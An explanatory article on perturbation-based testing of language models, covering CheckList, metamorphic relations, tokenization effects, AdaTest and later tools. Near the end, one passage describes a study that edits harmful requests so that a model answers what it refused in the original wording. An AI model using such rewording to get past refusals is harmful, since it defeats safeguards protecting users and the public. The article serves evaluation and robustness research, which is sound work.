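# Taxonomies of text perturbation for testing language models, from CheckList to modern LLMs

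## What a perturbation test is and the main kinds of edit

A perturbation test checks how a language model's output changes when a tester edits the input text in a known way. The edit is called a perturbation. If a model classifies restaurant reviews as positive or negative, a typo should not change its answer, but changing "the food was good" to "the food was not good" should reverse it. A taxonomy of perturbations sorts these edits into kinds and states what a correct model should do under each.

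Researchers built these tests because accuracy, the usual measure of quality, can hide a model's weaknesses. A developer normally trains a model on one part of a labelled dataset and reports its accuracy on the held-out part. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Beyond Accuracy*, which introduced the CheckList testing method, that this figure often overstates how well a model performs. The held-out part tends to share the biases of the training part, so a shortcut that worked in training works again in the test. A single percentage also doesn't show where the errors are. The team tested a version of BERT, a language model from 2018, that correctly labelled 92.7% of a standard set of review sentences. It still failed 74% of their cases built like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", which is negative.

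### One sentence under each kind of edit

In this example, a sentiment analysis model labels reviews as positive or negative. The right label for "Maria served us a great dinner in Boston" is positive.

| Kind of edit | Edited sentence | Right label |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | Maria servde us a great dinner in Boston. | positive |
| Case | MARIA SERVED US A GREAT DINNER IN BOSTON. | positive |
| Look-alike letter | Mаriа served us a great dinner in Boston. | positive |
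| Synonym | Maria served us an excellent dinner in Boston. | positive |
| Dropped word | Maria served us great dinner in Boston. | positive |
| Paraphrase | We had a great dinner in Boston, with Maria as our server. | positive |
| Passive voice | We were served a great dinner by Maria in Boston. | positive |
| Added irrelevant text | Maria served us a great dinner in Boston. The restaurant is on a corner. | positive |
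| Swapped name or place | Karen served us a great dinner in Denver. | positive |
| Layout | Maria served us (line break) a great dinner in Boston. | positive |
| Reversed meaning | Maria served us an awful dinner in Boston. | negative |

In the look-alike row, both a's in "Maria" are Cyrillic letters, so a reader sees the same name but a computer stores a different string. Layout edits are nearly as hard to see, and they happen whenever someone pastes text out of an email. Dropping words takes more care, because losing a "not" would reverse the meaning. The word-dropping tool in *perturber* (Tran, 2026), a software catalogue of edits from IBM Research, therefore deletes common function words but keeps negations, question words and words of logic.

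A few lines of code can produce a typo or a block of capitals. Paraphrases are harder to produce, so testers now usually get them from another language model and have to trust it to keep the meaning. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on text edited this way. For word edits, they had Llama 3.3 replace words with synonyms. For sentence edits, a parser identified the parts of each sentence and Llama rearranged them, for instance from active to passive. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering the sciences and humanities, the synonyms lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 7.72 percentage points, and the rearrangements lowered it by only 1.64.

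The paper presents this gap as evidence that models rely on surface vocabulary, but some unknown part of the 7.72 points probably comes from bad synonyms. In one of the paper's examples, the correct answer to a question about Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more to survival than others is "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of his theory. Llama's synonym edit changed this to "Ladder of necessities", although its instructions were to preserve specialist terms.

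### Edits that should change the answer and edits that should not

Ten of the eleven edits in the table are meaning-preserving, in the sense that the correct answer stays the same. Whether an edit qualifies depends on the task. Swapping Boston for Denver changes what the sentence says, but not whether the reviewer liked the dinner. If the task were to say where Maria works, the same swap would change the correct answer. Ribeiro and colleagues use place names in both kinds of test. Changing the location in a tweet about an airline should not change its sentiment. But when they replace "England" with "Turkey" in one of two questions about population, a model that detects duplicate questions should stop matching the pair.

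Changes to capital letters can also have different expected results. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collected 191 rules of this sort from earlier papers. Under one of them, reversing the case of every character should leave the sentiment of a text unchanged. Under another, putting only the nouns and adjectives in capitals should make the sentiment stronger, presumably because it reads as emphasis. If a taxonomy lists "case" as one kind of edit without giving a task and an expected result, the tester can't tell whether the model's output should change.

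A model can react too much to an edit, for example by labelling a positive review negative because of the typo "servde", or too little, by still labelling the review positive after "great" is changed to "awful". In *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, Niu and Bansal (2018) call these faults over-sensitivity and over-stability, and build a set of edits to expose each.

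A program that labels every review positive would pass a test that checks only for over-sensitivity, because a typo never changes its answer. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about moral reasoning, where a model that produced only generic, template-like text would score as perfectly invariant. CheckList therefore combines tests in which the answer should stay the same with tests in which it should change in a stated direction, and also includes simple labelled examples.

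Over-stability also occurs in much larger models. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave 50 programming problems to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and swapped pivotal words such as "max" for "min". They ran the code against the tests for the original problem, so a pass meant that the code did not reflect the swap. Only 54% of the answers failed, which the study counted as reactions to the swap. The true share may be lower, because this count included code that failed for unrelated reasons.

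Work of this kind goes back to the late 2010s. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) added a distracting sentence to the passages of a reading test. The average F1 score of sixteen systems, which measures word overlap with the right answer, fell from 75% to 36%. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) swapped two inner letters in each longer word of German texts, and one translation system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, fell from 34.2 to 3.4. *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) sorted its tests into competence, distraction and noise, and showed that the empty phrase "and true is true" distracted every system tested. Misspellings have since become less of a problem. *Typoglycemia under the Hood*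 (2025) cites later tests in which GPT-4 was nearly as resilient as humans.

### Metamorphic relations

A tester who wants thousands of cases needs a way to know the right answers. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is whatever decides if an output is correct. For language tasks, the oracle has usually been a person who labels examples by hand, which is slow and expensive. Metamorphic testing, introduced in 1998, avoids the problem by checking a program's outputs against each other.

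In the definition that Cho and colleagues follow, f is the model and x₁ to xₙ are two or more inputs. A metamorphic relation is then an implication from a relation between the inputs, R_i, to a relation between the outputs, R_o:

$$R_i(x_1,\dots,x_n) \Rightarrow R_o(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n))$$

If the inputs satisfy a relation R_i, the outputs must satisfy a relation R_o. For the typo in the table, R_i is "x₂ is x₁ with two neighbouring letters swapped" and R_o is f(x₁) = f(x₂). For the reversal, R_i is "x₂ is x₁ with its key adjective replaced by an antonym" and R_o is f(x₁) ≠ f(x₂). A test case fails when R_i holds and R_o does not. The failure rate is the share of cases that fail.

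Neither relation depends on knowing the correct label, so the tester can collect a million unlabelled reviews, put a typo in each, and count how often the model's answer changes. Cho and colleagues give an example from GPT-4 on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). GPT-4 answered "neutral" to one pair and "entailment" (it follows) to a paraphrase of it. The two answers cannot both be right, so the tester can detect a fault without knowing which one is wrong. On inspection, "neutral" was correct, because nothing in the text showed that the man it described was performing. He could have been playing at home.

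A metamorphic relation gives less information than a label. A model that calls the Boston review negative both before and after the typo passes the test, even if that label is wrong. The input relation also has to hold, and automatic edits don't guarantee that. If a paraphrasing model turns "a great dinner" into "a filling dinner", a less positive label may well be right, in which case the reported failure is a false positive. The test also needs a suitable way to decide whether two outputs are the same. One-word labels can be compared directly, but two free-text answers can agree in meaning while sharing almost no words, so Cho and colleagues compare either form or meaning, depending on the task.

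### Tokens, and why a typo changes them

Most language models process text as tokens rather than letter by letter. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a number, which the model uses to look up the vector that represents the token in its calculations. Tokenizers learn their vocabulary from text, mostly by frequency, so a common word tends to get its own token while a rare string is split into pieces.

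A misspelling can change the tokens a model receives. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) give the example of "doctor", which is one token in GPT-4o's vocabulary. Swapping the last two letters gives "doctro", which is split into two tokens, "doct" and "ro". The model then receives two numbers, neither of which is the number for "doctor". Changing capitals has a similar effect. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the word "apple" has 11 separate entries in GPT-4's vocabulary, and that a model has to learn the spelling separately for each. Replacing a Latin "a" with a Cyrillic "а" also changes the tokens, because the two are different characters.

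The evidence is mixed on whether typos cause wrong answers by changing how words are split into tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen small models that differed only in their tokenizers. Typos in easy English questions lowered accuracy by 15% on average relative to the clean versions, with losses ranging from 8% to 24% depending on the tokenizer. However, when they changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, six of the fourteen models got it wrong, even though both words are ordinary, unsplit tokens.

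In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran nearly the reverse experiment. They changed only how the text was split into tokens, so that "cat" might become "c" and "at". Across 20 benchmarks with random splits, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct 73.1%. All three had gone through instruction tuning, which is further training on requests and responses. Models without it produced near-gibberish when their input was split into single characters. So unfamiliar tokens do not necessarily break a model. But a typo both changes the tokens and removes some of the evidence about which word the writer meant, and an ordinary typo test cannot separate these effects.

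### Classifiers, prompted models and two ways of scoring

In 2020 the model under test was often a fine-tuned classifier, which is a general model such as BERT trained further on labelled examples of a single task until it returns a probability for each label. For the Boston review it might return 0.97 for "positive". Because the classifier can output only these probabilities, a tester can compare two runs by subtracting one score from the other. CheckList could also allow for small changes in the score. When Ribeiro and colleagues added a hostile phrase such as "You are lame" to a tweet, the test failed only if the sentiment score rose by more than 0.1.

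An instruction-tuned model is a large language model trained further to follow requests written in ordinary language. It has no built-in task, so the tester has to supply one in a prompt, for example by putting "Is this review positive or negative?" above the text. The fixed wording and layout around the text is the prompt template. The model replies in free text, so it might answer "Positive" or "The reviewer clearly enjoyed the meal". Cho and colleagues write the input as a pair ⟨i, p⟩, where i is the text and p the prompt, and they edit only i. If both changed, the tester couldn't tell which change had affected the answer.

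Free text makes scoring harder. One solution is to stop the model from writing anything. In log-likelihood scoring the tester lists the permitted answers in advance and computes how probable each one is, according to the model, as a continuation of the prompt x. For an answer made of the tokens t₁ to t_m the score is

$$\log P(t_1,\dots,t_m \mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\log P(t_k \mid x,\,t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})$$

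and the option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Every extra token adds another negative term, so some test software divides the sum by the length of the option. The method works only where the tester can read the model's probabilities and knows the options beforehand, as in a multiple-choice exam.

The other solution is to let the model answer freely and have an LLM judge, a second language model, mark the answer. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025), the judge receives the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and decides whether the response matches the correct answer in meaning. A judge can recognise "The reviewer clearly enjoyed the meal" as a positive verdict, but it can also make mistakes. Hua and colleagues found that the choice of scoring method strongly affects how sensitive a model appears.

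Judges can also check that an edit has kept the meaning. Tran scored answers to ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, by log-likelihood and used a judge to compare the original and edited questions. One question asked which option is not a form of precipitation. When "Which of the following" became "Which off the following", the top-ranked option changed from wind, the correct answer, to snow. A change between right and wrong on a single item is called a flip. In another question, which asked for an opaque object, doubled spaces changed the answer from a brick wall to stained glass windows.

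Tran chose twelve flips as illustrations, so they don't show how common flips are. Over all 1,172 questions, confusions like "off" for "of" lowered accuracy by only 0.85 percentage points on average, but around fifty answers changed on each model. Some became wrong and others became right by accident. It is hard to know how much to infer from a single flip, because log-likelihood scoring records only the top-scoring option, and a very small shift can reverse the order of two options with nearly equal scores.

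## CheckList: a grid of language skills and test types

CheckList is based on black-box testing, in which software engineers give a program inputs and check its outputs without looking at the code. Ribeiro and colleagues could therefore test paid services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in the same way as openly available research models.

The tester fills in a grid whose rows are capabilities, or language skills, and whose columns are types of test. For each cell, the tester works out how the skill matters to the task and writes one or more tests, though some cells stay empty. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten capabilities to start with.

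| Capability | Example of what a model should get right |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary and parts of speech | Asking if John is a teacher differs from asking if he is an accredited teacher. |
| Taxonomy (synonyms, antonyms, categories) | Becoming "more vocal" is the same as becoming "more outspoken". |
| Robustness | "No thakns" has the same sentiment as "no thanks". |
| Named entities | A complaint about a flight to Denver is still a complaint if the flight goes to San Jose. |
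| Fairness | "I am a black woman" is a neutral statement. |
| Temporal order | Someone who used to hate an airline and now likes it has a positive opinion. |
| Negation | "The food is not poor" is not a negative review. |
| Coreference (who a pronoun refers to) | If Melissa and Antonio are friends and "he is a journalist", the journalist is Antonio. |
| Semantic roles (who does what to whom) | "Does Anna love Benjamin?" means the same as "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" |
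| Logic | If question A duplicates question B, then B duplicates A. |

The grid has three columns, one for each test type. A minimum functionality test (MFT) is a set of simple labelled examples that checks one behaviour, like a unit test in software. An invariance test (INV) makes an edit that should not change the output, and a directional expectation test (DIR) makes an edit that should change it in a stated way. INV and DIR tests are metamorphic relations, so they can run on unlabelled text. An MFT needs labels, but labelling takes little work if the tester writes sentences that all have the same right answer.

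### Building one test of each type

For an MFT on negation, Ribeiro and colleagues turned the sentence "I didn't love the food" into the template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." Each name in braces stands for a list. {NEGATION} includes "didn't" and "can't say I", {POS_VERB} includes "love" and "like", and {THING} includes "food", "flight" and "service". The software fills the template with every combination of entries from the three lists, so these seven entries give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, including "I can't say I like the flight". All twelve are negative, so the tester need only label the template once. Google's service gave the wrong label for 76.4% of the sentences in this test.

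The INV test for named entities starts from real text. Ribeiro and colleagues took unlabelled tweets addressed to airlines, and the software swapped one place for another, so that a customer who had asked for flights to Cuba now asked for flights to Canada. A model fails a case only if its label changes and its probability also moves by more than 0.1. If ŷ is the predicted label, p the probability, x the original and x′ the edited tweet, the rule is

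$$\text{fail} \iff \hat{y}(x) \neq \hat{y}(x') \ \text{ and } \ |p(x)-p(x')| > 0.1$$

For two of the models, Ribeiro and colleagues counted a probability of the positive label between 1/3 and 2/3 as "neutral". If the swap moves this probability from 0.68 to 0.64, the label changes from positive to neutral, but the model passes because the shift is only 0.04. The model also passes if the probability moves from 0.95 to 0.75, because the label stays positive. A move from 0.75 to 0.60 is a failure because the label changes and the shift is large enough to count. The rule ignores trivial changes near a boundary, so CheckList's INV failure rates are lower than they would be in a study that counts every changed answer. The rule also requires a probability, which a chatbot's written reply doesn't provide.

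The DIR test adds a negative phrase such as "You are lame." to a tweet, and the sentiment score may rise by no more than the same margin of 0.1. Google's service failed 34.6% of these cases. The test is easy, because a model that ignored the added phrase would pass.

Thinking up entries for the lists takes time, so the software can suggest them. The tester writes "I really {mask} the flight", and RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that fills in missing words, suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret". The tester then sorts the suggestions into positive, negative and neutral lists, since "regret" in a list of positive verbs would make the label wrong. Some templates need no sorting, such as "This is a good {mask}", where almost any noun will do. RoBERTa can also produce edits, such as replacing a neutral word like "the" with another that fits the context. The software comes with ready-made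 lists of names, cities, nationalities and religions.

### Failure rates of five sentiment models

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the three commercial services in November 2019 and got similar results in April 2020. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa, both fine-tuned on film reviews. RoBERTa was 94.8% accurate on the reviews, about two points higher than BERT. The figures below are the percentage of test cases each model failed. They are historical and don't show how current models handle negation.

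| Test | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neutral sentences | MFT | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
| Plain positive or negative sentences | MFT | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Typo | INV | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Random web address or user name added | INV | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Place swapped | INV | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
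| Negative phrase added | DIR | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| Opinion that changed over time | MFT | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| "The food is not poor" | MFT | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | MFT | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | MFT | 96.8 | 90.8 | 81.6 | 55.4 | 54.8 |

The commercial services failed almost every case in which the negation came at the end of the sentence. BERT did little better, while RoBERTa failed only 7.2% of cases. The two research models did very badly on neutral sentences, but they were trained with only positive and negative labels, so these failures are weak evidence about their language skills. They did better than all three services on almost all the tests that didn't depend on the "neutral" label. Ribeiro and colleagues found this surprising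 because the companies advertised their services for social media and kept improving them with customer feedback.

The benchmark did not reveal the trouble with negation. About 18% of the film reviews in its validation set contain some form of negation, and BERT labelled 91.5% of those correctly. A likely reason is that real reviews usually contain other clues, which the template sentences lack. If a reviewer writes that a film is "not good" and then calls it dull and badly acted, a model can ignore the "not" and still get the right answer.

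### Question pairs and reading comprehension

Ribeiro and colleagues also used the grid to test whether models can tell if two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing. BERT and RoBERTa were both about 91% accurate on this task, which is above human accuracy on the benchmark. But when one question asked, for example, whether it is unhealthy to eat before 10pm and the other asked about eating after 10pm, BERT wrongly treated them as duplicates in 98.0% of cases, and RoBERTa did so in 34.4%. When the questions were about someone's life before and after becoming an agent, BERT failed every case and RoBERTa failed none. Rates this extreme are common in template tests because all the cases have the same form and the same right answer, so a model that always responds to that form in the same way passes or fails them all.

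Several of RoBERTa's results look like those of a model that treats two questions as the same if the names are in the same order and as different if they aren't. It failed 98.6% of pairs like "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?", which mean the same but name the people in opposite orders. It failed 100% of pairs like "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?", which mean different things but keep the order. It also failed every case that asked whether Nicole is related to Heather and then whether Heather is related to Nicole, which mean the same.

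Such a model should have done well on another test, with pairs like "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?", where swapping the names changes the meaning. The paper also reports a 100% failure rate for RoBERTa on this test. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, noticed that the released version labelled such pairs as duplicates, apparently by mistake, and corrected it. If the published figure comes from the mislabelled version, RoBERTa classified every pair correctly.

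The third task was reading comprehension, in which a model finds the answer to a question in a short text. Ribeiro and colleagues used a larger BERT model with a word-overlap F1 score of 93.2. It failed every test like "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor.", where the question was who is not an actor. When the text described a tiny purple box in the room and the question was what size the box was, the model answered "purple", and it failed 82.4% of such cases. Typos in the question changed its answer in only 11.6% of cases.

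One template in this task measured gender bias. The text mentions a man and a woman and says that one is not a doctor and the other is, and the question is who is a doctor. When the woman was the doctor, the model wrongly picked the man in 89.1% of cases. When the man was the doctor, it wrongly picked the woman in 3.2%. The pattern reversed for "secretary", where the model wrongly picked the man in 4.0% of cases and the woman in 60.5%. The negation was equally hard each time, so it can't explain the difference. The model was weak at negation in general, failing 67.5% of an ordinary test with a negated text, and it seems to have relied on the stereotype instead.

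### Two user studies

To see whether other people could use the grid, Ribeiro and colleagues tried it with two groups. One was the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment service in the table. This team already had its own benchmarks for negation and emojis, and had been through many rounds of customer complaints and repairs. In a session of about five hours, it came up with roughly 30 tests, half of them MFTs, and had time to build about 20. Some of the tests covered things Ribeiro and colleagues hadn't thought of, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou" and implied negation, as in "I wish it was good".

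The team reported many bugs it had not known about and said it would adopt the method. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because Ribeiro himself worked at Microsoft Research, the researchers helped build the tests, and the study did not compare the results with five hours of testing by the team's usual methods.

In the second study, eighteen people with experience in language processing, split into three equal groups, spent two hours testing BERT on the Quora task. For comparison, one group got no guidance. Another got short descriptions of the capabilities, and the third got those descriptions plus the templates and word suggestions. All three groups wrote only MFTs.

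| Average per person | No guidance | Capability list | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Serious bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Participants rated the severity of the bugs they found, and a bug counted as serious if it scored at least 3 out of 5, meaning that it was worth investigating and fixing. When another person rated the bugs again, the totals were nearly identical.

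Most of the gain came from the list. The descriptions alone raised the number of serious bugs found from 2.2 to 5.5. Templates multiplied the number of cases by about forty but raised the number of bugs found by only 0.7, which is well within the spread the paper reports for these groups. People without the list mostly tested typos, vocabulary and synonyms. The exact numbers are imprecise because each group had only six people, but a written taxonomy seems to help testers check for problems they would not otherwise have looked for.

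### Where the method falls short

Ribeiro and colleagues call their ten capabilities a starting point and expect users to add more. The Microsoft team did so in its one session, proposing to test whether the model handles texts of different lengths and sentiment that depends on what people expect. For example, "There was no air conditioning" is a complaint only because customers expect air conditioning.

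Template sentences are also artificial. Few customers write sentences like "I don't think, given my history with airplanes, that this is an amazing staff". Ribeiro and colleagues answer that the INV and DIR tests offset this by editing real tweets. But in their sentiment results, no INV or DIR test had a failure rate above 34.6%, and all the rates near 100% came from templates. A failure rate of 100% means that a model failed on every sentence the tester generated, but customers may very rarely send such sentences.

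Editing real text also causes problems. *AEON* (2022), a method for grading test cases automatically, notes that existing tools often generate sentences that are unnatural or whose label no longer fits, which cause false alarms. Luz de Araujo and Roth found a different fault in some of the DIR tests for sentiment. These tests add a word such as "somewhat" and require the model not to become more confident. Their BERT model's average confidence was already 0.97, so it had almost no room to rise and the tests were nearly impossible to fail. They also object that confidence is not the same as strength of feeling, since a model can be quite certain that a review is mildly positive.

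Passing a test is weak evidence too. All three commercial services always labelled sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues warned against concluding that the services were fair, because the sentences were very simple. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) later supported this warning. Ribeiro and Lundberg started from CheckList cases on sensitive topics that had exposed no fairness failures in commercial models. After one round of new suggestions from a language model, they found that Microsoft's service labelled "I am a racial minority" as negative.

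### Tests that language models propose

That search used AdaTest, a tool that Ribeiro and Lundberg built because CheckList covers only what its users think of. The tester opens a topic that already holds a few tests. AdaTest puts about seven of them into a prompt, and GPT-3 writes between 25 and 150 more. AdaTest runs these on the model under test and shows the tester the ones that fail most clearly or come closest to failing. The tester keeps the valid ones and throws out the rest, such as a test that requires "I'm tired of being silenced" to be classified as not negative. The next prompt draws on the tests that were kept, so GPT-3's suggestions move towards sentences that the model under test gets wrong.

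One tester looked for negative reviews that the Microsoft service would classify as positive, and only had to choose among suggestions to find one. The service's confidence in "positive" was 0 for "This is not good". It rose to 0.28 for a sentence saying that the writer didn't think the pizza was any good, and to 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

Ribeiro and Lundberg compared AdaTest with CheckList by having ten people with a background in machine learning and language processing use both. Each person tested the Microsoft service and the next-word suggestions of GPT-2, an older text generator, with eight minutes for each combination of topic and tool. Participants found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. In 80 pairings of a person and a task, only one person did worse with AdaTest, by a single test. Some of the failures were in topics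 where the original CheckList tests had found failure rates of only 4% and 0%. For example, the Microsoft service got "I really liked this place" right but labeled "I really like this place" neutral.

People without technical training seemed to gain even more. Ribeiro and Lundberg asked 24 Americans, half of them progressive and half conservative, to find harmless political statements that a toxicity detector would flag. Participants found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as with a tool where they typed their own sentences. They always used the typing tool first, so practice may explain some of the gain, though Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that it accounts for a factor of 2.5 at most. Participants also wrote statements on behalf of the other political side. Independent raters accepted statements as things they might post themselves only half as often when the writer came from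 the other side as when the writer came from their own. The choice of testers therefore still matters when a language model does most of the writing.

These experiments count the failures that people find, which is the right measure for a bug-finding tool. They can't show how often a model fails in use, because AdaTest selects sentences that are likely to make it fail. CheckList templates have a similar weakness, but at least the tester chooses the sentences before seeing the model's results.

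In *SYNTHEVAL*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2024) used a language model at an earlier stage than AdaTest, in which a tester still picks the topic. They had Llama 2 write 100,000 sentences for each task, starting from random words in existing datasets. Llama 2 and a smaller specialised classifier then labelled every sentence. People read through the 10,000 sentences on which the two models differed most, looking for patterns to turn into templates. They found 12 patterns for sentiment and 8 for toxic language.

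One of the classifiers, a large RoBERTa model fine-tuned on 15 sentiment datasets, was 92.4% accurate on the standard film reviews but only 10.17% accurate on sentences of the form "I thought this book was awful. I was wrong." Ribeiro and colleagues had tested a smaller RoBERTa model on nearly the same idea, using sentences about a plane that turned out not to be awful, and it failed only 7.2% of cases. The comparison is loose, because the models differ and CheckList also accepted "neutral" as an answer. Still, it suggests that passing a test with one wording may be weak evidence that a model will pass with another.

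The method can also miss errors. If Llama 2 and the classifier make the same mistake, no human reads the sentence. Zhao and colleagues noticed that the classifiers often misclassified ironic sentences, but they could not express irony as a template, so their tests don't cover it. They also say their readers may have overlooked patterns.

Rauba, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Aware Testing*, point out a statistical problem with any search for failures. If a tester checks hundreds of groups of cases, some will look bad by chance, but correcting for this with a stricter threshold misses real failures. They propose having a language model read a description of the data and suggest a few likely failures, such as worse predictions for elderly patients. Their software, SMART, then checks each suggestion against the data and drops those without support.

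SMART works on tables rather than text, and Rauba and colleagues leave text to future work. In a test on prostate cancer records, accuracy for the worst group it found differed from the average by 37 percentage points for one type of model, compared with 26 points for the best rival method. Without the check against the data, the difference was only 17 points, so much of the benefit came from discarding the language model's bad guesses. Rauba and colleagues also deliberately corrupted a model's predictions for certain groups. SMART missed none of these groups when there was one, 5% when there were two and 38% when there were three. This simulation probably overstates how well SMART finds such groups, since they were based on gender, race, age, income and education, which a language model would be likely to generate first.

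SMART can check its guesses against recorded outcomes, but with text, somebody has to decide whether a generated test is valid and whether the model's reply is a failure. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) derived tests from the safety claims that developers publish about their models, and looked for harmful requests that a model refuses in the original wording but answers after an edit. Automatic classifiers flagged 312 such cases, but when people checked them, only 19 (6.1%) kept the intent of the request and had a reply that complied. CheckList is still a starting point for work of this kind. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) cites it as the forerunner of its approach, and combines LLM judges with fixed rules and human review because the judges have biases.

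The tools described so far depend on a person's or a language model's idea of what might go wrong. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) instead derives its categories from test results, by grouping items that the same models pass and fail. On 2,664 tasks and 18 models, a sample of 50 tasks chosen using these groups scored 0.81 on a measure of agreement between rankings, compared with 0.34 for a random sample. The groups can capture a weakness that nobody had thought to name. But the method only sorts existing items, so it can't reveal a weakness in handling implied negation, for example, unless somebody has written a test for it.

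### Training on the tests

After a test exposes a weakness, a developer may want to train the model on the failed cases, but the model could then learn to pass the test without gaining the skill. Luz de Araujo and Roth measured this with BERT models and the three sets of tests from the CheckList paper. They trained the models on some of the tests and held others back. In the mildest version, they held back a single test, such as one of several on negation. In a harder version they held back a whole capability, and in the hardest a whole test type, such as all INV tests.

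Their score G combines the pass rate on the tests, s_T, with ordinary performance on the task's benchmark, s_iid:

$$G = 2\,\frac{s_T \cdot s_{iid}}{s_T + s_{iid}}$$

This is a harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low, so a model can't make up for poor ordinary performance by passing the tests. In the results below, the models were trained first on ordinary data and then on a mixture of ordinary data and test cases.

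| Task | No training on tests | Tests seen in training | Single test held back | Capability held back | Test type held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.9 | 93.9 | 90.0 | 80.4 | 71.9 |
| Question pairs | 74.7 | 94.3 | 79.2 | 75.9 | 75.3 |
| Reading comprehension | 67.6 | 89.8 | 68.2 | 63.5 | 62.9 |

Training raised the score by about 20 points on the kinds of tests the model had seen. On capabilities it had not seen, the score rose by only 7 points in sentiment and about 1 in question pairs, and fell by 4 in reading comprehension. A developer who looked only at the second column of scores would greatly overestimate the improvement.

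Training a model on one test sometimes made it do worse on a related one. The Quora tests include question pairs where swapping the names keeps the meaning ("Is Natalie dating Sophia?") and pairs where it doesn't ("Is Matthew lying to Nicole?"). The two kinds of pair look almost the same but need opposite answers, so a model trained on only one kind can learn to give the same answer to every pair of this form and fail the other test.

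Without ordinary data in the mixture, the results could be much worse. Luz de Araujo and Roth trained the models on INV cases by penalising any difference between the predictions for the original text, ŷ₀, and for the edited text, ŷᵢ:

$$\ell(\hat{y}_0,\hat{y}_i) = -\sum_{k}\hat{y}_0[k]\,\log \hat{y}_i[k]$$

Here k runs over the possible labels. A model that always answers "negative" with complete certainty gets a penalty of zero, whatever the text. One sentiment model trained in this last stage only on INV and DIR cases came close to doing this. It labelled 95% of film reviews as negative, although only 47% were. On the MFT sentences, it labelled less than 1% as negative, although 43% were. In reading comprehension, a model trained on all the tests but no further ordinary data dropped from 84.6% to 3.8% exact answers on the benchmark, while models trained this way got almost perfect scores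 on the MFTs. Luz de Araujo and Roth advise against training on behavioural tests with current methods.

Luz de Araujo and Roth had seen a similar pattern a year earlier in hate speech detection. In *Checking HateCheck* (2022), they trained BERT on HateCheck, a set of tests modelled on CheckList. Accuracy rose on individual held-out tests and on insults against groups missing from the training cases. It did not rise on whole categories of held-out tests, and the models got worse on real tweets.

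Ribeiro and Lundberg argue that the trouble comes from training once and stopping. They fine-tuned a RoBERTa model on Quora questions and tried to repair its failures. Training on CheckList examples fixed some topics but often broke others, and accuracy on PAWS, a separate, harder set of sentence pairs, fell from 44.4% to 32.9%. With AdaTest, they trained in several rounds, searching for new failures after each one and adding them to the training data. This raised accuracy on PAWS to 53.8%. The extra rounds helped because the first repair often taught the model a new shortcut. For example, after training on pairs like becoming "more patient" and "less irritable", the model also treated becoming "more British" and "less American" as the same thing. A second round can correct this mistake if the search finds it.

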